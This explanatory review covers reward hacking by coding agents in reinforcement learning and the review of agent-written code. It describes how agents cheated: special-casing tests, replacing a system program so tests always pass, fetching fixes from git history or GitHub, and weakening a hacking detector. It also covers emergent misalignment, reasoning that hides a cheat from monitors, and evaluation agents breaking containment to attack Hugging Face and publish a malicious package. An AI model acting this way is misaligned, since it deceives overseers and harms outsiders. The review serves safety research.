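An experiment of this kind would compare agents by their test results, but an agent can sometimes make tests pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheating on a benchmark inflates one score, but cheating during reinforcement learning also changes the model, because training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

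### What a passing test leaves out

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to compression. Developers want a fix to work, leave the rest of the program alone and be readable. A test suite reduces these goals to a pass or a fail, and training optimises only that result. A patch for the Django username bug that rejected only the names in the tests would therefore earn the same reward as a real fix.

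| Kind of cheating | In the username bug | Usual defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the tests | Rejecting only the names that the tests list | Hide some or all of the tests | Inputs that the agent can guess from the issue |
| Altering the checker | Changing the tests so that they accept the old behaviour | Restore the test files before scoring | Changes to other programs that the tests rely on |
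| Finding the answer | Copying the `\Z` from Django's later code | Delete the history, restrict the network | Copies elsewhere, or in the model's memory |

GRPO can make a rare cheat common, because it reinforces a lone cheat as strongly as a real breakthrough. Tasks with faulty tests are especially risky. When the tests reject every correct fix, all honest attempts score 0 and only a cheat can score higher than the rest of its group, so cheating is all the agent can learn from the task.

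Jose and Stastny (2026) used this effect deliberately in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests and told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about ways to get around them. The model didn't learn to cheat in every run, but when it did, it was cheating nearly 100% of the time by the end of training, which lasted only 24 steps.

A model can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating introduced at an earlier training stage grew catastrophically under reinforcement learning, even in otherwise weak models, and carried over to unfamiliar kinds of tasks. This matters for groups that first train their model to imitate another model's sessions, because a session that passed the tests by cheating looks like a success.

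### The fix is often still in the repository

After a program restores the code to the commit before the fix, the hidden directory where Git stores the project's history may still hold later commits, including the one that contains the answer. *Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation*, a 2025 report on SWE-bench's issue tracker, raised this problem for the benchmark.

Planted bugs have a wider version of the same flaw, because the fix is the original code, which is in the repository's history and in every published copy of the project. In self-play, the injector searches that history for old fixes to undo, but the solver must not see them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the training program therefore deletes the whole history once the bug is in place and starts a new one with a single commit. The paper doesn't measure how much cheating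 this prevents.

Deleting local history is not enough if the agent can go online. The Qwen Team removed branches, tags and links to the online repository before training Qwen3-Coder-Next. The agent learned to reconnect to GitHub or download the project again only in the later stages of reinforcement learning, so a check of the environment at the start of training would have missed it. The team says nobody had reported this behaviour before, and that it emerged as the model became more capable.

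The team kept the network on because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, it added a rule that blocks any command containing both a repository link and a word associated with downloading, and returns a message that the action is forbidden. After reading sessions by hand, the team concluded that the rule had "effectively eliminated" the cheating, but it gives no rate.

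A rule that looks for particular words can only block the routes its author thought of. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent got the original source code in four ways, including by downloading the finished package from a package index. Such a download need not involve a repository link, so the Qwen Team's rule, as described, could miss it. He and colleagues instead disabled Git, hid the history and blocked all outside connections except to approved services. The agent could then still get the project's code from outside only if an approved service hosts it.

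With these protections, reinforcement learning on about 6,000 tasks with planted bugs raised Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. An agent can therefore learn a great deal under tight restrictions. It is unclear how much the restrictions reduced cheating, because He and colleagues did not train a second model without them.

### The one measured effect

Song and colleagues report the only before-and-after figures. While training SWE-Master, they blocked two commands that display a project's history, when collecting sessions from the teacher models and during reinforcement learning. The agent got a warning if it tried either command. They then tested the finished models on SWE-bench Verified with the commands blocked and with them allowed.

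| Model | Resolved, commands blocked | Resolved, commands allowed | Cases of attempted cheating | Success rate in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

Access to the history did not raise either score, and the 3-point drop in the second row could be run-to-run noise. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were bad at this kind of cheating because they had never practised it. The success rates in the last column are close to the overall rates, but agents may look for the answer mainly when they are stuck. If so, those issues are harder than average, and the 57% success rate on them could still include some copied fixes.

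The number of cases fell from 51 to 28 after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the warnings taught the model to avoid the commands. The model trained with the block in place, so these figures don't show what it would have learned without the block. The Qwen Team's experience suggests that it would have become better at finding the answer.

### Protecting the checker, and reading the sessions

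Self-play SWE-RL restores the test files before scoring, but this doesn't protect the other software that the tests depend on. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) built an environment with many tests that the agent could neither overwrite nor special-case, and expected cheating to require real reasoning about each problem. GPT-OSS 120b instead learned to replace a system program that the tests needed with one that always reported success.

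Scoring in a separate container gives better protection. The Qwen Team runs the agent in one container and the tests in another. If only the agent's patch moves between them, changes to system programs stay in the first container. The patch can still contain code that recognises the tests or interferes with them when it runs, so this defence works best alongside tests that the agent hasn't seen.

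Some cheats will get past all of these barriers, and someone has to read the sessions to find them. Because reading thousands of sessions by hand was impractical, He and colleagues had other AI agents do it. They found several of their examples of reward hacking this way and could then close the loopholes.

A detector can also affect the reward directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested this on Qwen3-4B in a coding environment where the model could overwrite the tests. It compared several ways of handling sessions that a detector had flagged, such as giving them a negative reward. The best ones performed about as well as training in an environment without the loophole.

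This approach depends on the detector and gives the agent a reason to fool it, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. Closing each loophole avoids this problem, but the team has to keep finding new loopholes.

### Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat can do more than make agents worse at fixing bugs. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents (invented articles and posts that resemble ordinary training text). They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these cheats.

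The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When working on code for a tool that detects reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of cases. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

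Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Three other measures worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

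Inoculation seems to work because the prompt permits the cheat, so the model can learn it without learning to disobey. A model that cheats against its instructions is also practising disobedience, and it may become more disobedient in general. The method limits the damage from cheating, but the model still cheats. Jose and Stastny add that such prompts can make a model learn to cheat faster.

### What the replications found

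Outsiders don't have Anthropic's models or training environments, so they have repeated the experiment with open ones.

| Models | How they learned about the cheats | Wider misbehaviour | Effect of inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Prompts or synthetic documents | Strong | Reduced it by 75–90% |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes each | Prompts or synthetic documents | Some, varying by model and run | No measurable benefit |
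| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompts, with or without synthetic documents | Clear increase | Prevented it |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | By trial and error | Almost none | Not tested |

The second row comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained four models on programming-contest problems with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to use them, even though the prompt also included a request not to. When the models had learned about the loopholes only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

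Misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the runs that relied on documents, the average rate over six tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this came from a single test, in which the model assists a trading firm and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. The worst model did so in 65% of trials, but averaged only 2.4% on the other five tests. A repeat with a different random seed gave 39% instead of 65%. The comparison model, which was trained the same way but without loopholes, also misbehaved slightly more after training, so cheating may not explain all of the increase.

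Golechha and colleagues also found that some models wrote out honest reasoning about a problem and then submitted a cheat. This happened more often when training strongly penalized drifting from the starting model (the β term in GRPO). A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these cases.

The Llama experiment by Jose and Stastny supports Anthropic's result more clearly. Models that cheated without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned, while those that cheated with one scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny then tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair weaknesses.

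The model appeared to accept this view, defending reward hacking in debates and approving of its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents were supposed to break an existing link between cheating and bad conduct, but they probably strengthened it. What a model says about cheating is therefore a poor predictor of how further training will affect it.

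### The strongest counterexample

Yudelson and Ivanov came closest to ordinary repository training. They did not tell their models about any cheats, and they used a varied set of coding environments, including some based on SWE-bench. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b found the cheats by themselves, and after training they also cheated more often in some unfamiliar environments. However, the trained models showed almost no wider misbehaviour on Anthropic's six tests for it, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

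Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke the effect. Partway through training, they told the model that cheating was one of the clearest signs of a misaligned AI and that it must never cheat. The model cheated less for a short time, then went back to cheating, but it still didn't misbehave elsewhere. Both models did develop emergent misalignment when fine-tuned directly on examples of bad behaviour, so they are not immune to it.

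One possible explanation is that a model with many different cheats learns a set of techniques, while a model with two or three learns to represent itself as a cheater. Another is that synthetic documents encourage a model to represent reward hacking as a single trait associated with malice. The training may also have been too weak. Kimi was hard to train, and Yudelson and Ivanov discarded the end of GPT-OSS's run because the model had begun to produce random text.

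A comment under their post claims that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning failed and were never published. If so, the published studies overstate how often emergent misalignment occurs. Another comment quotes a similar result from OpenAI, which found no misaligned persona in one of its models during training. But that model rarely succeeded at cheating, so it is a weak test.

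Passing the standard tests doesn't prove that a model is safe. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it. Anthropic found in separate work that training for more epochs (passes through the data) sometimes made inoculation less effective.

There is stronger evidence that cheating leads to more cheating. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some exploits became more likely to use others, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat. Qwen models did so only when asked. An agent can therefore learn to look for weaknesses in whatever scores it without becoming hostile to people in general.

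### From the scorer to a real company

In July 2026, this kind of interest in a scorer led agents to attack a real company. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. Between July 11 and 13, some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, as it describes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

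In an independent investigation published on August 26, METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed interested mainly in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers.

This account fits the pattern that Yudelson and Ivanov describe, in which a model pursues a good score without showing general malice. It also shows that such a model can do serious harm. But investigators have to infer an agent's motives largely from what it wrote, and Golechha and colleagues found that written reasoning can leave out the real plan. An agent that repairs ordinary bugs may also be less likely to attack an outside system than one in a cybersecurity evaluation, which asks agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

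A second failure, this time during training, occurred on September 20, when an agent in an OpenAI run got past a network restriction and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to an OpenAI report covered by the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. The consequences were much smaller than in July. The Qwen Team had seen a similar failure, in which agents in training found ways to reach outside help that their developers had not anticipated.

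### What stopped and what resumed

After the July attack, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause, which the company announced on August 18, lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer and restarted on August 28.

Anthropic also disclosed, on July 30, that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during evaluations that the company had set up incorrectly. On August 31, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

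By September 25, OpenAI had announced a second, broader pause that would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the agent that had got past the network restriction, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

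In September, OpenAI also proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Nuclear and offshore oil regulators have long used them. Before starting a training run, the developer would have to show that it could contain the agent.

### Are these responses adequate?

The pauses were a serious response. Both companies interrupted work central to their business, and OpenAI's second pause covered far more than the run that had failed. The companies also disclosed what had happened, and METR was able to investigate the July attack independently. Many of the weaknesses can be fixed. For instance, He and colleagues blocked general internet access and still trained a much better agent.

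However, each pause followed an incident that safeguards had failed to prevent. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The September failure came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Stopping a run for two weeks gives engineers time to improve containment, but doesn't change what the agent learns afterwards if the reward still favours cheating.

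Safety cases could address some of these objections, especially if someone outside the company has to approve them. The main difficulty is that the agent changes during the run. The Qwen Team's protections seemed sufficient until its model became capable enough to get around them. A safety case based on tests of the starting model would not have covered this, so the developer would need to repeat the tests during training and stop the run if the agent found a new way around the protections.

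The case would have to cover the reward as well as the network. Better containment would make it harder for an agent to reach an outside system, but the agent could still learn to cheat inside its container and carry the habit into later work. An agent that had already learned to look for the scorer wouldn't be stopped by better tests, though they would reduce the reward for cheating. Developers can use methods from existing experiments to search sessions for new cheats and to test the model in environments unlike those it trained in. Those experiments don't yet establish what rate of cheating would be low enough to let a run continue.

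## What happens when agents change code at scale

A company can stop a training run when its agents start to cheat, but after release, each project that receives an agent's code has to decide for itself what to accept. Some projects now receive more code than their reviewers can read closely.

### How much code agents contribute

Most studies of this question use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The first release contained 456,535 pull requests, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and a cutoff of August 1, 2025. Accounts of later updates differ, but in either case the dataset covers agents from 2025. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the May 2026 update changed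 only metadata, while *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) uses a smaller table of 71,677 pull requests that continues to October 2025.

Pull requests also miss agents that commit straight to a repository. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for other traces, such as an agent's own account, a signature in the commit message or a configuration file. They compared their count of commits, which runs to October 2025, with the pull requests in AIDev:

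| Agent | Pull requests | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex and Cursor leave almost no commits under their own names because projects squash their pull requests into single commits, which erases the attribution. Claude Code mostly commits directly.

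In projects with at least one commit attributed to AI, such commits rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These shares are minimums because many tools leave no trace in commits. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions from the code itself. They estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions produced in the US, which may include code from AI tools other than agents.

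Agents also appear to do different work depending on whether pull requests or direct commits are counted. New features make up 43.0% of agent pull requests and 29.4% of human ones. Of Claude Code's direct commits, 55.4% mention a bug fix, compared with 41.8% of people's direct commits in the same projects. For Devin, which works in both ways, features make up 45% of pull requests and 21% of direct commits, while fixes make up 27% and 46%. The difference therefore seems to depend more on how people use an agent than on which agent they choose.

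### Who accepts the changes

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, of which developers merged 6,774 (61%). In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that developers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Of those merged, 54.9% needed no further changes, so about 46% of the 567 were merged as first submitted. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a lower acceptance rate for Claude Code, 66%, in a different sample. It also reports higher rates for documentation, build configuration and automated checks than for features and bug fixes.

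These rates are a weaker measure of quality than they seem, because the person who accepts a change is often the one who asked for it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, but a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of whoever started the agent. In AIDev's 2,807 more popular repositories, only 39.7% of agent pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the one that opened them, and 24.2% received a formal review.

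Developers accepting their own agents' work may also explain some very fast merges. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 18,375 agent-supported pull requests in Java projects with 95,759 human ones. The agent-supported changes were larger, with a median of 93 changed lines against 52, but developers merged them after a median of 0.6 hours, against 9.7 hours for the human ones. The median project had only three people opening pull requests, so many developers were probably approving work they had just asked an agent to do.

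Agents look worse when compared with people working on the same projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) notes, in its survey of earlier studies, that developers merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same authors wrote themselves. When developers gave a reason for rejecting a pull request, it usually concerned the project's context.

### Do agents follow a project's instructions?

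Many projects now record that context in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads at the start of a session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked whether agents follow the instructions in these files. They extracted 6,552 instructions from 621 versions of the files, choosing ones that were explicit, could be acted on and should leave visible evidence. "Run the linter" did not qualify, because the resulting files don't show whether anyone ran it. A language model then wrote a checking script for each instruction, and 4,123 scripts met the acceptance rules. For 2,053 of these, the researchers found at least one agent commit to check.

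On average, agents complied 59.8% of the time, but few instructions had a compliance rate near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked and 37.3% in none. This split is partly because 26.3% of the instructions had only one relevant commit and so could score only 0 or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% scored 0 or 100%.

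The average is less reliable, because only 71.3% of the 94 scripts that one of the researchers inspected correctly tested their instruction. Some treated an example in the file as a strict requirement, which makes compliance look too low, and many passed when there was nothing to check, which can make it look too high. A maintainer can conclude that writing a rule down often works, but some rules have no visible effect and need a check that doesn't depend on the agent.

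Reviewers point out some of what agents miss. In Farrag's example, an agent changed the documentation of a project called Phoenix, and the reviewer suggested using a function from a file the agent had not touched. Farrag found such pointers to existing code in 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests. The pointers were more common in larger repositories for both agent and human pull requests, and Farrag did not establish a robust difference between the two.

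### Review becomes the limiting step

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

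AI probably explains only part of the increase. Comparing developers with their own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same months, gives a main estimate of 1.46 times. Two other methods found smaller average effects that were not significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company also had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools. In repositories from before 2022, the average gain after adoption was 12%, which was not significant.

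Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company closed the gap mainly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the earlier shares and the volume have the same early-2025 baseline, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% / 11%), and the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. So people did more review in total, but most of the increase was approvals without comment. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-authored still took about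 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With autocomplete and two generations of agents combined, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

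They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. In its standard form, the function is

```
Y = [w·X^ρ + (1 − w)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)      where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ
```

Here w is the weight of the earlier output, and σ measures how easily it can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose X and H both start at 1 and have equal weight. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights give such a limit when σ is below 1. A better code-writing agent can't raise that limit unless it also reduces the human effort that later stages require.

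### What a flat revert rate shows

If reviewers were approving much worse code, developers should have to revert more of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature within two weeks of merging an AI-authored change. These findings are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality.

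A flat revert rate is weak evidence about faults that take longer to appear or are harder to see. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and they may fix it with a new patch instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests by the same estimate, but the data don't show whether those fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Even if the revert rate stays flat, tripling the volume of changes means users encounter three times as many that are later reverted. Neither reverts nor bug-fix pull requests measure outages or whether code has become harder to change.

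Results from public repositories are similarly mixed. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For the agent OpenHands, the revert rate was higher than for humans, 1.38% against 1.03%. They also looked at files in which a person had fixed a bug and identified who had made the previous change. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This suggests that agents are not introducing large numbers of new bugs, but the method counts only fixes by people, so it misses any bug that one agent introduced and another repaired. There has also been less time to find bugs in recent commits.

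### Is agent-written code less secure?

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), the most direct recent comparison with human code, found two kinds of security weakness less often in agent pull requests than in human ones. A password or other credential was written into the code in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Code that could execute untrusted text as a program appeared in 0.2% of agent pull requests and 0.8% of human ones. Both differences are statistically significant, but two uncommon weaknesses aren't enough to show whether agent code is safer overall. The mix of tasks may also affect the rates, since a change to documentation gives little opportunity to write a password into a program.

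*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) finds that agents' patches meant to improve security often repeat the same weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. Developers still merged many of these patches, and often rejected others because of inactivity or missing tests. The paper doesn't compare them with human security fixes, which might contain similar flaws.

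Agents can also harm outsiders without their code passing through a project's review. In one of the misconfigured evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created a malicious package on PyPI, the public index Python developers install libraries from. Anadolu Agency reported that the package ran on 15 systems. Like the attack on Hugging Face, this affected people who had no part in the test.

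### A model that has practised sabotage

The injector in Self-play SWE-RL is trained to break a program while its tests still pass, which is much of what a saboteur wants to do. The paper acknowledges the risk of misuse. The injector and solver share weights, so releasing the trained solver would also release the injector.

The training differs from real sabotage in ways that should limit the danger. A planted bug counts only if the project's original tests catch it, whereas an attacker would choose a bug that no test covers. The solver sees the deleted tests, and the injector gets little reward for a bug that the solver can never repair. The reward also doesn't depend on deceiving a person who reads the patch. Deleted tests are easy to spot in a pull request, but only if a reviewer looks, and about half the pull requests at He and colleagues' company received an approval without comment.

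No published experiment appears to have measured a model's ability to sabotage code before and after self-play, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

### Agents learning from agents

Agent-written changes are also becoming part of the data used to train later agents. SWE-RL's data ended in August 2024, before AIDev's coverage begins, but newer datasets can't exclude these changes as easily. In AIDev, a filter on account names like the one used for SWE-RL could catch at most the pull requests by Copilot and Devin, which are 8.6% of the total. The other 91.4% came through developers' accounts.

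People often connect training on agent-written code to model collapse, the theory that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output gradually lose rare patterns and accumulate errors. The theory fits best when generated data replaces human data and nobody filters it. It fits repositories less well because the older human code remains, people keep adding to it, and a change usually enters the main branch only after somebody accepts it.

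Learning from another model can help, as in SWE-Master, where the largest gain came from imitating sessions by two other models. But the researchers knew where those sessions came from and could select them by test results, which is harder with an unlabelled commit. A gradual loss of variety also wouldn't show up in resolve rates.

Turning pull requests into training tasks carries a more specific risk. If an agent wrote both the fix and its tests, the pipeline uses the fix as the reference patch and the tests to determine the reward. Both may miss the same case, and training would then reward a later agent for missing it too. Voria and colleagues cite a study in which 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, simplified stand-ins for parts of the program, compared with 26% of other test commits. Mocks are often useful, but a test that relies on them can pass even when the real parts would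 not work together.

Khosravani and Mockus mention the possible feedback loop as a reason to identify AI-written code, but their census measures only how common such code is. Evidence so far shows that agent-written changes are entering the record of software changes, but has not established that they have made any later model worse.

### What could help

Labeling agent-written code would make auditing and data filtering easier, but current traces are very incomplete. Searching for Claude Code's own account finds 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 commits that Khosravani and Mockus identified by combining methods. Useful labels would have to remain after commits are squashed and cover agents that work under a developer's name. Reviewers and researchers could use them to decide which code to check, but the labels wouldn't improve the code.

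Separate accounts would provide such a label and also let a project limit what agents may do. If a project assigns rights by account, an agent that uses a maintainer's account has all of the maintainer's rights. The evidence for limits comes mostly from training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* improved a model substantially with Git disabled and most of the network blocked. This shows that an agent can still be useful under tight limits, but not how much harm those limits prevent in live projects.

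Staged merging would let low-risk changes through after automated checks and reserve human review for the rest. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review. Choosing them by past acceptance rates would be a mistake because developers readily accept some risky changes, such as those to build configuration files, which can control which programs run with the project's credentials. No controlled trial appears to have compared staged merging with ordinary review.

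The case for independent tests is stronger, because agents in experiments have repeatedly exploited tests they could see or alter. A project can keep some tests where the agent can't see or alter them, and require a person to approve any change that deletes a test. These measures would catch the crudest form of bug-planting. Review would still be necessary, since maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed the developers' own tests.

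Automated review has spread fastest and has the least evidence behind it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) asked developers about their use of AI for review and their difficulty handling the volume of pull requests. Its results don't suggest that AI review removes this difficulty, and its interviews suggest that overloaded teams may be more likely to adopt it. Farrag cites a study in which comments by AI reviewers led to changes less often than human comments did. Some of the comments that led to no change may have been correct but unimportant, so this doesn't measure how often the AI reviewers were wrong.

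Measuring an automated reviewer's error rate would require changes with known faults. A company could have an injector plant bugs in copies of its repositories, mix the buggy changes with sound ones, and count how many bugs the reviewer misses and how many sound changes it flags. The result would apply best to bugs like the planted ones, which may differ from the mistakes that agents and people make. The company would still learn more about its reviewer from this test than from knowing that 84% of pull requests received an automated review.
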